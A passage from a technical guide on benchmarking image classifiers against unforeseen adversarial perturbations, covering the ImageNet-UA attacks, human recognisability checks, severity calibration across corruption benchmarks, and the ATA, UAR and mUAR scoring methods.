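| The test perturbation itself, in training, tuning or selection | Robustness to a seen perturbation |
| The same type at other strengths | Extrapolation to a new strength |
| Other members of the same family | Robustness to an unseen type from a familiar family |
| Nothing from the family, with pretraining data checked | Robustness to an unseen family |
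| Pretraining data that nobody outside can inspect | Robustness with unknown exposure |

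## Choosing the test perturbations

After deciding which families to hold out, an evaluator has to choose or build the individual perturbations. The set should be varied, because a model can pass many tests for one weakness and still have others. Each perturbation should leave the correct label unchanged, because otherwise an answer marked wrong may be right. Its strength should be adjustable, and the limit on that strength should be defined exactly so that two laboratories testing the same model allow the same altered images. It also has to run fast enough that other researchers will use it.

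Few attacks had all of these properties when Kang and colleagues reviewed them for the 2020 version of ImageNet-UA. Some used generative networks, which produce new pictures and can be unstable or work only on simple images. One searched through rotations and shifts by brute force. Others needed a physical object, such as modified eyeglass frames that fool face recognition, so they worked on only one kind of picture.

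### How ImageNet-UA builds an attack

Each attack in the 2023 version adjusts the hidden settings δ of a visual effect A(x, δ), within the limit ε, and looks for those that make the loss largest:

$$\delta_{\text{adv}}=\underset{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}{\text{argmax}}\ L\big(f(A(x,\delta)),\,y\big).$$

(Kaufmann and colleagues print "argmin", presumably by mistake, since minimizing the loss would help the classifier if the loss is cross-entropy.) The formula A has to be differentiable, meaning that the image changes smoothly as a setting changes. PGD can then work backwards from the loss, through the network and A, to find which way to move each setting.

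The Snow attack works like this.

1. Take an empty grid and place numbers at scattered random positions.
2. Pass a small filter over the grid, which spreads each number into a snowflake. A larger number makes a brighter flake.
3. Lay the flakes over the photograph and run the classifier.
4. Work out, for each number, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
5. Move the numbers a little in those directions.
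6. If the numbers together exceed the limit, shrink them back to it.
7. Repeat from step 2, for 100 steps in total.

At medium strength, the limit is an L2 norm of 15. Suppose three flakes have the numbers 12, 16 and 0. Their norm is 20, so the attack scales them down to 9, 12 and 0. Because the attacker cannot brighten every flake, it does best by brightening those that most disrupt the network's predictions. In the 2020 version, the search also adjusted the direction of the snowfall, so Snow scores from the two versions come from different attacks.

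The other seven core attacks follow the same scheme.

| Attack | Effect on the picture | What the search adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | Overlays concentric rings, like those in a tree trunk | The inputs to the sine wave that draws the rings |
| Glitch | Greys the picture and cuts it into horizontal bars | The shift of each colour channel within each bar |
| JPEG | Alters the picture in its compressed form | The frequency values that describe each small patch |
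| Gabor | Covers the picture with striped noise | The scattered values that generate the noise |
| Kaleidoscope | Overlays randomly coloured polygons | The colour of each polygon and the brightness of its border pixels |
| Pixel | Averages the colours within square blocks | The degree of averaging in each block |
| Elastic | Warps the picture | The direction and length of the local shifts |

Running all eight at one strength takes 740 gradient steps per image, each with a forward and a backward pass through the network, while ImageNet-C needs 75 forward passes. The extra computation is worthwhile. When Kaufmann and colleagues replaced the gradients with a random search of 1,000 forward passes per image, average accuracy was 74.1%, compared with 7.2% under the gradient search.

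The suite has eleven more attacks. Fog and Blur imitate familiar conditions. Whirlpool twists the picture, and Klotski slides blocks of it around. Polkadot adds coloured circles, Prison adds bars, and fractional Brownian motion adds layered noise. HSV changes the colours, Edge perturbs only the outlines of objects, and Texture whitens everything except the outlines. Mix blends in a picture from another category, which could change the correct label at high strength.

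Kaufmann and colleagues kept these eleven attacks out of the core set to make evaluation faster and to give developers something to tune on. They chose the core eight for diversity and for effectiveness against both small and large models. Because the selection favoured effective attacks, a score on the core set probably understates accuracy against the full suite. Some of the tuning attacks also resemble core ones. Whirlpool moves pixels much as Elastic does, and Polkadot covers the picture with coloured shapes, as Kaleidoscope does. A developer who tunes on all eleven has therefore seen attacks similar to several of those in the test.

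### Random or optimised settings

Any of these attacks can also run with random settings instead of the search. Kaufmann and colleagues evaluated six versions of ResNet-50 both ways, including the ordinary and L2-trained versions compared earlier. The table gives accuracy in percent and mCE, the ImageNet-C error score, for which lower is better.

| Training | Random settings | mCE | Optimised settings |
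|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.2 | 76.7 | 1.6 |
| AugMix | 59.1 | 65.7 | 3.5 |
| DeepAugment | 60.2 | 61.1 | 3.0 |
| Mixup (blends pairs of training images) | 59.9 | 69.2 | 4.8 |
| L2 attacks, ε = 5 | 43.2 | 89.0 | 13.9 |
| L∞ attacks, ε = 8/255 | 40.6 | 85.1 | 10.0 |

The random versions rank the six networks in almost the same order as ImageNet-C, with a rank correlation of 0.89 if lower mCE counts as better. The correlation is −0.66 for the optimised versions. Six networks are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but the reversal clearly involves more than one pair of models.

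Random changes reduce the L2-trained network's accuracy by 12.9 points, from 56.1% on clean images to 43.2%, and the ordinary network's by 20.9 points, from 76.1% to 55.2%. So the table doesn't show that L2 training makes a network more sensitive to random changes. The L2-trained network's higher mCE (89.0, against 76.7) doesn't show this either, because mCE also counts errors that a network would make on clean images. The result does support using the ordinary network where nobody is attacking, because it will be right more often.

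The optimised result, 13.9% against 1.6%, supports the claim that L2 training helps against an attacker with full access to the network, even one using effects unlike those in training. But the protection is weak, since the attacks still make the network misclassify about three quarters of the images it would otherwise classify correctly.

The averages also hide large differences between attacks. In a test on 1,000 images, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 75.2%. Random versions of the attacks barely lowered it for Snow (74.8%), JPEG (74.3%) and Pixel (74.1%). In the main results, however, optimised Snow reduces accuracy to 0.1%. Random Kaleidoscope polygons reduce accuracy to 6.3%, so optimising them can lower it only a little further. A low Kaleidoscope score therefore mainly shows that unfamiliar shapes disrupt the network, whether or not an adversary has placed them.

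An attacker who cannot inspect the model falls between the two cases, and may optimise images against a different network. Images optimised against a small vision transformer, which has a very different design, lowered the ResNet-50's average from 56.4% with random settings to 43.2%. A direct attack in the same experiment lowered it to 13.2%, compared with 1.6% in the main results, so the experiment probably used weaker settings.

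Random perturbations are better for testing a product that will encounter weather and worn lenses, provided that their frequencies and strengths resemble real conditions. The random versions here are only starting points for an attack, and their frequencies and strengths are not based on real conditions. The evaluator needs the optimised versions if the product will face adversaries.

### Whether people can still recognise the images

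Kaufmann and colleagues paid people to label images attacked at medium strength. Participants chose a category from a list or marked the image as too corrupted, which they were instructed to do only when necessary. Four people rated each image, and the majority decided. The last column of the table is 100 minus the sum of the first two.

| Images | Correct (%) | Corrupted or ambiguous (%) | Wrong (%) |
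|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.4 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| JPEG | 93.4 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Gabor | 93.4 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Kaleidoscope | 93.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Pixel | 92.6 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| Elastic | 92.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Wood | 91.4 | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| Snow | 90.0 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| Glitch | 80.2 | 16.0 | 3.8 |
| Reported average under attack | 91.2 | 4.5 | 4.3 |

(The eight attack figures actually average 90.8% correct, a small discrepancy.) People still recognise most of the images, so the attacks preserve meaning reasonably well, except for Glitch, which left one image in six unreadable or ambiguous. Accuracy fell by about four points, and the type of error also changed. On clean images, nearly every failure was an image that people found unclear. Under attack, outright mistakes rose from 0.4% to more than 4%.

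A model that recognizes images as well as people do should therefore score about 91% on average and 80% on Glitch. These figures are only a rough limit. A network may use cues that people ignore, as the fine-tuning experiment on LAION-C suggested. But the participants had at most 200 categories to consider (the text gives both 100 and 200), while an ImageNet classifier has 1,000. A model's own accuracy on clean images is usually a tighter limit. For example, a ResNet-50 that gets 76.1% of clean images right is unlikely to do better on attacked ones. The best model in the 2023 text scores 27.7%, so the human limit hardly matters for now.

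The check may also not apply to stronger models, because attacks are optimised against a particular model. OpenAI observed in 2019 that an attack with a large budget uses all of it only against strong defences, so the same attack distorts images more when the model is harder to fool. Kaufmann and colleagues do not say which network they attacked to make their study's pictures. If that network was weak, the attack would produce more distorted pictures against a stronger model than the participants saw. Evaluators of a new defence should therefore have people label a sample of the images produced by attacking it. They should do the same for the high-strength setting, which the human study did not cover.

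Corruption benchmarks also need to check that labels still hold after the perturbation. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests methods for steering the internal features of vision models, leaves out ImageNet-C's highest severity because it often hides the object. Whether a label still holds can also depend on the task. An elastic warp doesn't change the fact that an image shows a dog, but it can move the dog out of the box that marks its position in an object-detection dataset. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, adjusts its annotations where a corruption changes the number of people to count.

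### Severity levels in different benchmarks

Benchmarks commonly number their severity levels from 1 to 5, which invites readers to treat level 3 of one corruption as equal to level 3 of another. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, tested this assumption on 59 degradations from three collections. They applied each degradation to 5,000 photographs and measured how far the results differed from the originals. One of their measures was the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

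$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the mean squared change in pixel value. A lower PSNR means a larger change, and a fall of 20 decibels (dB) means that the typical change is ten times as large. The table gives some of their results in decibels. ARNIQA is a model that rates image quality.

| Degradation | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, ImageNet-C version | 27.5 | 22.9 | 20.8 |
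| Gaussian blur, ARNIQA version | 50.0 (no change) | 27.4 | 21.3 |
| JPEG compression, ImageNet-C version | 28.1 | 26.7 | 24.4 |
| Frost, ImageNet-C version | 12.4 | 9.7 | 9.8 |
| Elastic stretching, ImageNet-C version | 14.4 | 18.7 | 18.2 |

Level 1 blur is visible in one collection but has no effect in the other. Even within ImageNet-C, at level 3, frost changes pixel values about seven times as much as JPEG compression does. Elastic stretching changes the picture more at level 1 than at level 5.

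PSNR is also an imperfect measure of perturbation strength because it heavily penalises an overall change in brightness, which people barely notice. Becker and colleagues do not treat it as a measure of how difficult a perturbation is for a model. Their other measures also need checking. At level 5 the two blurs have nearly the same PSNR, but their changes in SSIM, which compares local structure, are 0.032 and 0.393. A gap that large suggests that SSIM was calculated differently for the two blurs.

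Careful calibration only partly solves the problem. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) describes six new corruptions whose designers used PSNR and SSIM to match the severity levels to ImageNet-C's before testing any model. At level 5, the new corruptions were still often harsher than the old ones. A visibly stronger corruption may also do less harm to a model. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about images, found that glass blur did the most harm at its lowest severity and the least at its highest.

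At best, a severity number ranks the strengths of a single corruption. A useful report gives the actual settings and the measured distortion, and does not average "level 3" results from different benchmarks as though they were equally hard.

### Whether a finite set can stand for future perturbations

Kang and colleagues concede that ImageNet-UA "does not provide an exhaustive guarantee over all conceivable attacks". They argue that a varied held-out set has worked well in other studies of changed test conditions, and that a good score at least shows robustness to several effects missing from earlier attacks, such as occlusion and simulated weather. The 2023 score averages eight attacks with equal weight, as though a future attacker were equally likely to choose any of them, but nobody has evidence that this is so.

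A theoretical result helps explain why a guarantee is out of reach. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, bound the difference between a model's average losses under two attacks, L₁ and L₂:

$$L_1-L_2\le M\,(\bar r_1+\bar r_2)+D.$$

Here $\bar r_1$ is the furthest, in L2 distance, that the first attack can move the network's raw category scores for an image, averaged over the test images, and $\bar r_2$ is the same quantity for the second attack. M limits how fast the loss can change with the scores, and D is a sampling error that shrinks as the number of images grows. If the second attack is tested and the first is still unknown, the evaluator can estimate $\bar r_2$ but not $\bar r_1$. The bound guarantees that the unknown attack does little more harm than the tested one if both move the scores very little,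 but nobody can check in advance that the unknown attack meets this condition. A future attack that moves the scores a long way might still do little harm, but the bound does not guarantee this.

Evaluators can still make a finite set more representative. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measure whether two corruptions test the same thing by training one network on each, plus a third on clean images:

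$$O=\max\Big\{0,\ \tfrac12\Big(\frac{R_2^{(1)}-R_2^{(0)}}{R_2^{(2)}-R_2^{(0)}}+\frac{R_1^{(2)}-R_1^{(0)}}{R_1^{(1)}-R_1^{(0)}}\Big)\Big\}.$$

$R_j^{(i)}$ is the share of its clean accuracy that the network trained on corruption i keeps under corruption j, where i = 0 means training on clean data. Suppose the clean-trained network keeps 50% under both blur and noise, and the blur-trained and noise-trained networks each keep 90% under their own corruption. If the blur-trained network keeps 60% under noise and the noise-trained network keeps 70% under blur, the two ratios are 0.25 and 0.5, so the overlap is 0.375.

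The noises, blurs and pixelation in ImageNet-C overlapped strongly. They make up eight of its fifteen corruptions, so an average over the benchmark favours models that resist damage to fine texture. Laugros and colleagues also found that two simple corruptions, painting over the border of the picture and covering a square inside it, overlapped with none of the fifteen. Three of four networks known for good ImageNet-C results did worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 on both.

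The taxonomy by Becker and colleagues also shows this gap. It sorts degradations into twelve groups by their cause (the environment, the sensor and optics, image processing, or data transfer) and their visible effect. ImageNet-C's corruptions, including the four extra ones, fall into nine of these groups and leave out occlusion, data-transfer faults and changes over time. Checking for omissions with such a grid takes little effort and can be done before training any networks.

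Some evidence suggests that benchmarks with more varied corruptions better predict how networks perform on unusual real images. In a second paper, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) sorted 40 corruptions into six categories by overlap and assembled thousands of random benchmarks from them. They tested a varied group of networks and measured how well each benchmark's results correlated with the networks' losses of accuracy on five collections of unusual real images, such as sketches and objects seen from odd angles. The average correlation was 0.668 for six corruptions from only two categories, 0.716 for six corruptions from six categories, and 0.748 for eighteen from six categories. The correlation for ImageNet-C was 0.702. Benchmarks that drew unevenly on the categories had lower correlations.

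The gains are modest, and even a correlation of 0.748 leaves almost half of the variation between networks unexplained. ImageNet-C also predicted results on ImageNet-V2, a new set of ordinary photographs, better than the new benchmarks did. These findings don't concern attacks, so they apply to ImageNet-UA only by analogy. If balance matters there too, the core set has a weakness, because Wood, Gabor, Kaleidoscope and Snow all lay something over the picture, which gives overlays half of the total weight.

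Developers can also train on an attack once it is published. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues already use ImageNet-UA's core attacks in training, so a later model may have any of the eight in its knowledge set. They reveal attacks one at a time and retrain the model briefly after each. They set a lower standard for the period just after a new attack appears and a higher one for when the developers have had time to respond. Evaluators can then use a finite list of attacks to measure how robust a model is to each new attack and how quickly its developers can repair the model.

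## Setting perturbation strengths and scaling scores by adversarial training

An evaluator must also choose a distortion size for each attack, and this choice can determine which model looks robust. Kang and colleagues gave rules for choosing sizes in their transfer study of May 2019 and developed them into a full procedure in later versions of the work. The evaluator trains networks on each attack and measures their accuracy against it. This accuracy helps the evaluator find sizes of similar difficulty across attacks, and then serves as the reference score for other models.

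### Why a single size misleads

In their transfer study, Kang and colleagues ran five types of attack (L∞, L2, L1, JPEG and Elastic) at six or seven sizes each, 32 combinations in all, against networks trained on the same five attacks. To show how a careless choice of sizes can distort the results, they then removed the small sizes for L1, JPEG and Elastic, and the large sizes for L∞ and L2.

The remaining numbers were all correct but misleading. L1 looked stronger than L∞, L2 and JPEG only because its weak versions were missing. The full results also showed that training on other attacks protected against mild Elastic warping, though in the remaining numbers it seemed to give almost no protection against Elastic.

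A single perturbation size is the narrowest range an evaluator can test, and which model scores higher can depend on the size chosen. Suppose one model has 80% accuracy under a small warp and 10% under a large one, while another has 70% and 40%. The first model scores 10 points higher at the small size but 30 points lower at the large one.

Some effects appear only across a range of perturbation sizes. In the transfer study, training on Elastic at sizes of 4 or more generally raised accuracy against Elastic at those sizes, but lowered it against every other attack. OpenAI gives an example in which stronger L∞ training at first improves a network's accuracy against both L∞ and L1 attacks. Even stronger training then lowers accuracy against L1 and leaves accuracy against L∞ about the same. A developer who tried only the weaker settings would wrongly expect more L∞ training to keep helping against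 L1.

### Why the sizes of different attacks do not compare

Each attack measures ε in its own units, so the same value can be almost harmless for one attack and severe for another. In the code that Kang, Sun and colleagues released with their paper, four attacks have a listed size of 8. At that size, the best networks trained on the attack being tested keep 84.8% accuracy under a JPEG attack measured in the L2 norm, 66.9% under the L∞ attack, 57.0% under Elastic and 41.2% under Snow.

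Difficulty grows with perturbation size at different rates for different attacks, so a conversion factor would not solve the problem. Doubling the L∞ size from 16 to 32 reduces the best accuracy from 40.1% to 12.9%, while doubling the Fog size from 4,096 to 8,192 reduces it only from 67.9% to 64.7%.

Even within a single norm, perturbations of the same size can differ in strength between datasets. An L2 change of 320, spread evenly, moves each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by about 5.8 steps out of 255, but each of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet image by only 0.8. The best L2-trained networks keep 67.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at this size, but about 83% on ImageNet-100 at the similar size of 300.

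Researchers can still draw some conclusions without a common scale if a pattern holds at every size. Kang and colleagues matched five L2 training sizes (300 to 4,800) with five L∞ sizes (1 to 16), and found that the L2-trained networks were slightly worse against L∞ attacks and better against all others. This held at every size at which L∞ training was useful, so the result didn't depend on how either ε translates into difficulty. Most comparisons are less one-sided and need a common scale.

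### Adversarial Training Accuracy

The common scale is Adversarial Training Accuracy, or ATA. For an attack A at size ε, it is the best accuracy that any network trained on A reaches against that attack:

$$\text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon)=\max_{M'\in\mathcal{T}_A}\text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon,M').$$

Here $\mathcal{T}_A$ is a set of networks trained against attack A at different perturbation sizes, and Acc is accuracy under the attack. The networks are all ResNet-50s for ImageNet-100 and ResNet-56s for CIFAR-10.

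The network that scores best at a given test size may have trained at a different size. A network may become worse at classifying clean images if it trains on very large distortions, or lose most of its accuracy under a stronger attack if it trains on very small ones. If networks trained at sizes 4, 8 and 16 score 60%, 67% and 64% when attacked at size 8, the ATA at size 8 is the highest of these scores, 67%. If the network trained at size 16 had scored 70%, the ATA would be 70%.

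Kang and colleagues use adversarially trained networks because undefended ones are too easy to fool. An ordinary ResNet-50 fails against many attacks at sizes a person would barely notice, so an evaluator could not use it to tell a moderate attack from a severe one. Attacks also use their full distortion allowance only against strong networks.

### Choosing the six sizes

The transfer study gave two qualitative rules for choosing the range of perturbation sizes. At the smallest size, a network trained on the attack should do about as well as an ordinary network does on clean images. At the largest, the attack should either substantially reduce the trained network's accuracy or change the images enough to confuse people. The 2020 text adds numbers to these rules and gives the following procedure for a new attack on ImageNet-100.

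1. Find a smallest size at which a network trained on the attack scores within 3 points of clean accuracy, which is about 87%.
2. Keep doubling the size until the attack pushes trained networks below 25%, or until people can no longer reliably recognise the images.
3. Train one network on the attack at each size in this grid.
4. Attack every one of these networks at every size, and record the highest accuracy at each size as its ATA.
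5. Choose the six sizes whose ATA values lie closest to those of the L∞ attack at sizes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.
6. Attack the model under test at the six chosen sizes.

For CIFAR-10, the threshold in step 2 is 40% instead of 25%, because there are fewer categories and a guess is more likely to be right.

The grid for the Gabor attack contains ten sizes: 6.25, 12.5, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,200. This means ten training runs and 100 pairs of network and test size. Of the 210 ways to choose six of these sizes, the closest match to L∞ is 6.25, 12.5, 25, 400, 800 and 1,600. The ATA values at these six sizes are 84.0, 79.8, 79.8, 66.2, 44.7 and 14.6, compared with 84.6, 82.1, 76.2, 66.9, 40.1 and 12.9 for L∞. The average gap is just over 2 points.

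The selection skips 50, 100 and 200 because Gabor becomes harder slowly over that range. Increasing the size sixteenfold, from 25 to 400, lowers the best networks' accuracy by only 13.6 points. Using six sizes that each double the previous one would have put too many of them there. The top size, 3,200, was not needed because 1,600 already reduces accuracy to 14.6%.

The table gives the sizes and ATA values that Kang and colleagues published for ImageNet-100. Each cell contains the size, then the ATA in percent. The last column is the sum of the six ATA values.

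| Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 1: 84.6 | 2: 82.1 | 4: 76.2 | 8: 66.9 | 16: 40.1 | 32: 12.9 | 362.8 |
| L2 | 150: 85.0 | 300: 83.5 | 600: 79.6 | 1,200: 72.6 | 2,400: 59.1 | 4,800: 19.9 | 399.7 |
| L1 | 9,562.5: 84.4 | 19,125: 82.7 | 76,500: 76.3 | 153,000: 68.9 | 306,000: 56.4 | 612,000: 36.1 | 404.8 |
| JPEG (L∞) | 0.0625: 85.0 | 0.125: 83.2 | 0.25: 79.3 | 0.5: 72.8 | 1: 34.8 | 2: 1.1 | 356.2 |
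| JPEG (L2) | 8: 84.8 | 16: 82.5 | 32: 78.9 | 64: 72.3 | 128: 47.5 | 256: 3.4 | 369.4 |
| JPEG (L1) | 256: 84.8 | 1,024: 81.8 | 4,096: 76.2 | 16,384: 67.1 | 65,536: 46.4 | 131,072: 41.8 | 398.1 |
| Elastic | 0.25: 85.9 | 0.5: 83.2 | 2: 78.1 | 4: 75.6 | 8: 57.0 | 16: 22.5 | 402.3 |
| Fog | 128: 85.8 | 256: 83.8 | 512: 79.0 | 2,048: 68.4 | 4,096: 67.9 | 8,192: 64.7 | 449.6 |
| Gabor | 6.25: 84.0 | 12.5: 79.8 | 25: 79.8 | 400: 66.2 | 800: 44.7 | 1,600: 14.6 | 369.1 |
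| Snow | 0.0625: 84.0 | 0.125: 81.1 | 0.25: 77.7 | 2: 65.6 | 4: 59.5 | 8: 41.2 | 409.1 |

The matching works well for the first four sizes. At the fourth, for example, every ATA lies between 65.6% and 75.6%. It works much less well for the last two. At the sixth, ATAs range from 1.1% for JPEG to 64.7% for Fog.

Part of the mismatch comes from the doubling grid, which is too coarse for an attack like JPEG. Accuracy under JPEG drops from 34.8% to 1.1% when the size doubles from 1 to 2, and a size in between would presumably have come closer to the 12.9% under L∞. For fog, the accuracy of trained networks stays far above 25%, so the limit presumably came from what people can recognise. OpenAI says it judged this limit by looking at attacked images, without formally testing human accuracy, so another evaluator might reasonably have allowed thicker fog.

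CIFAR-10 needs its own calibration, and Kang and colleagues published one for six attacks.

| Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 1: 91.0 | 2: 87.8 | 4: 81.6 | 8: 71.3 | 16: 46.5 | 32: 23.1 | 401.3 |
| L2 | 40: 90.1 | 80: 86.4 | 160: 79.6 | 320: 67.3 | 640: 49.9 | 2,560: 17.3 | 390.6 |
| L1 | 195: 92.2 | 390: 90.0 | 780: 83.2 | 1,560: 73.8 | 6,240: 47.4 | 24,960: 35.3 | 421.9 |
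| JPEG (L∞) | 0.03125: 89.7 | 0.0625: 87.0 | 0.125: 83.1 | 0.25: 78.6 | 0.5: 69.7 | 1: 35.4 | 443.5 |
| JPEG (L1) | 2: 91.4 | 8: 88.1 | 64: 80.2 | 256: 68.9 | 512: 56.3 | 1,024: 37.7 | 422.6 |
| Elastic | 0.125: 87.4 | 0.25: 81.3 | 0.5: 72.1 | 1: 58.2 | 2: 45.4 | 8: 27.8 | 372.2 |

### UAR and mUAR

UAR, short for Unforeseen Attack Robustness, adds up a model's accuracy at the six sizes and divides by the sum of the ATA values:

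$$\text{UAR}(A,M)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

Suppose a model's accuracies against L∞ average 33.3% and add up to 200. Its UAR against L∞ is 200 divided by 362.8, or 55.1%. If its accuracies against Fog have the same total, its UAR against Fog is 200 divided by 449.6, or 44.5%.

The model makes the same number of mistakes under both attacks, but it reaches 44.5% of the reference accuracy for Fog and 55.1% for L∞. The Fog score is lower because networks trained against Fog are more accurate under Fog than networks trained against L∞ are under L∞. For a developer, this means there is more known room for improvement on Fog. A user who only wants to know how often the model will be wrong needs the raw accuracy instead.

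The difference also depends on the choice of sizes. If Kang and colleagues had allowed thicker fog, both the model and the reference networks would probably have done worse, and the UAR could have risen or fallen. The UAR of 44.5 therefore applies only to Fog at those six sizes.

mUAR is the average UAR over several attacks. In the 2020 text it covers six:

$$\text{mUAR}(M)=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{A}\text{UAR}(A,M),\qquad A\in\{L_1,\ \text{Elastic},\ \text{JPEG},\ \text{Fog},\ \text{Snow},\ \text{Gabor}\}.$$

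An ordinary ResNet-50, for instance, has UARs of 20.1, 24.9, 1.8, 15.8, 11.9 and 4.9 on these attacks, which gives an mUAR of 13.2. The average leaves out L∞ and L2, the attacks developers most often use in training. The mUAR of a model trained on one of the remaining six attacks would mix seen and unseen perturbations.

Anyone reporting an mUAR also needs to list the attacks it averages over. OpenAI's 2019 summary suggested starting with four attacks (L1, the L2 version of JPEG, Elastic and Fog), and an average over these is not comparable with the six-attack score.

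The division has only a small effect on mUAR. Dividing by a larger sum gives an attack less weight, but the sums for the six attacks range only from 356.2 (JPEG) to 449.6 (Fog). JPEG therefore accounts for 18.5% of the total weight and Fog for 14.7%, compared with 16.7% if the weights were equal. An unscaled average over the same sizes would therefore rank most models in much the same way. The balance between attacks comes mostly from choosing comparable sizes, and the division mainly expresses the score as a percentage of what training on the attack achieves.

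### Why UAR divides sums

UAR could instead have been defined as the average of six ratios, each an accuracy divided by its own ATA. The published JPEG values show why this would be a bad idea. The model in the table is invented.

| JPEG size | Model's accuracy (%) | ATA (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 80 | 85.0 | 0.94 |
| 0.125 | 75 | 83.2 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 65 | 79.3 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 72.8 | 0.62 |
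| 1 | 15 | 34.8 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.00 |

The model's accuracies add up to 282.2 and the ATA values to 356.2, so its UAR is 79.2. Averaging the six ratios instead would give 95.2 and make the model appear to nearly match networks trained on JPEG, although its accuracy is lower than theirs at five of the six sizes, and by almost 28 points at one.

The problem comes from the last row. The model gets 98% of its answers wrong at that size, but its ratio is 2 because the reference networks do even worse. If its accuracy there fell from 2.2% to zero, the mean of ratios would drop from 95.2 to 61.9, while the UAR would drop only from 79.2 to 78.6.

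Chance errors would have the same exaggerated effect. ImageNet-100 has 5,000 validation images, so an ATA of 1.1% means 55 correct answers. The sampling error for that ATA is about 0.15 points, or 13% of its value, compared with 0.5 points, or less than 1%, for an ATA of 85.0%. Averaging the ratios would give the least reliable ratio as much weight as the most reliable.

Dividing sums biases UAR toward the distortion sizes with the highest ATA values, because it makes UAR an average of the six ratios weighted by ATA. For JPEG, the three smallest sizes receive 69% of the weight and the largest receives 0.3%. A model that matched the reference at the three smallest sizes and got every image wrong at the other three would still have a UAR of 69. An evaluator who cares about strong attacks should therefore publish the six accuracies alongside the score, or plot them against distortion size.

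### How far to trust the reference score

OpenAI interprets a UAR near 100 as performance comparable to that of a defence with prior knowledge of the attack. This standard is slightly too demanding, because ATA uses the best network for each size, whereas the model under test has to handle all six sizes by itself. Even networks trained on the attack usually score below 100 for this reason. In the 2020 text, networks trained on Elastic at sizes 2, 4 and 8 have UARs of 68, 81 and 91 against Elastic. The best scores against each attack are all above 80 and often above 90, so a new model that scored 85 against an unseen attack would be close to what a single network trained on that attack achieves.

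In other cases the reference is too easy to beat, because ATA is the best result from only one architecture and one training recipe. On full ImageNet, Kaufmann and colleagues attacked several L∞-trained networks at size 4/255. A ResNet-50 kept 38.9% accuracy, while a ConvNeXt-base, a more recent design, kept 58.0%. With that ResNet-50 as the reference, the ConvNeXt would score 149 at this size. The comparison overstates the effect of architecture, because the ResNet-50 was trained at 8/255 and the ConvNeXt at 4/255. ATA would also have used the best of several ResNet-50s, which might have done better than this one. But the gap is large enough to make a reference based only on ResNet-50 doubtful.

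Training data also affects the score. The ImageNet-100 reference networks were trained on 100 categories. As the earlier clean accuracies show, a ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 and then limited to choosing among those 100 is 7.5 points more accurate on clean images. A defence trained on all 1,000 would keep some of this advantage at the smallest distortion sizes, where ATA is only about 85%, and might score above 100 there without being more resistant to the attack.

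Smaller details of training can also affect the reference. Between the transfer study and the 2020 text, Kang and colleagues raised the weight decay, which discourages large weights, from 0.000005 to 0.0001. They also chose the attack size for each training batch at random between zero and the maximum, because this helped against smaller distortions. Another laboratory could make different choices and get different ATA values for the same attack and architecture.

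An outdated ATA does not change the ranking of models on a single attack, because every model's accuracy is divided by the same number. In an mUAR, it changes how much each attack counts, so it could reverse the order of two models with close scores. The larger problem is that a score of 100 no longer marks the best that a defender with advance knowledge of the attack could do. Updating the ATA values would fix this but make new scores incomparable with old ones. A sensible compromise is to keep the published values for comparisons over time and also report raw accuracies, which anyone can rescale later.

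A more basic problem with using adversarial training as the reference is that a low ATA, such as the 1.1% for JPEG, may mean either that the attack has destroyed the information in the image or only that training against it failed. If people can still recognise the images, the low ATA reflects a weakness of the training method, and a model that matches it deserves little credit.

### What the published values save

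Calculating ATA for a new attack takes a lot of computing. Each network in the 2020 text went through its training images 90 times, with ten attack steps and one weight update per image for most attacks. ImageNet-100 has roughly 130,000 training images, so one training run takes about 130 million forward and backward passes. Training at ten perturbation sizes takes about 1.3 billion. An Elastic run takes nearly three times as much computing because its training attack has 30 steps.

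Scoring a model against one attack with published ATA values takes 6 million passes (six perturbation sizes × 5,000 images × 200 attack steps), less than 1/200 of the compute needed for the adversarial training. Kang and colleagues note that their values are enough to compute UAR for a new model "using adversarial evaluation alone". They also released the trained networks, so an evaluator can check that a local copy of an attack gives the expected accuracies.

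The published reference accuracies (ATA) can be reused only if the new model is tested in the same way. Kang and colleagues computed them with targeted attacks, each aimed at one wrong category. An attack that accepts any wrong category is easier, so it would lower the tested model's accuracy but not the published ATA, and the score would be too low. An attack with too few search steps would inflate the score. In the 2020 text, 50 and 200 steps gave nearly the same results for the networks tested, but this may not hold for an unusual defence.

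The released code includes scripts for attacks not on the list. These scripts compute ATA from a set of training and test runs and choose the six sizes, but the evaluator has to supply the trained networks.

### Three fixed strengths in the 2023 version

In the 2023 version of ImageNet-UA, Kaufmann and colleagues fix a low, a medium and a high strength for each attack. They average the raw accuracies across attacks at one strength, a score they call UA2, instead of using ATA or UAR. Their main results use the medium strength.

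| Core attack | Norm on the settings | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | L∞ | 1/255 | 3/255 | 6/255 |
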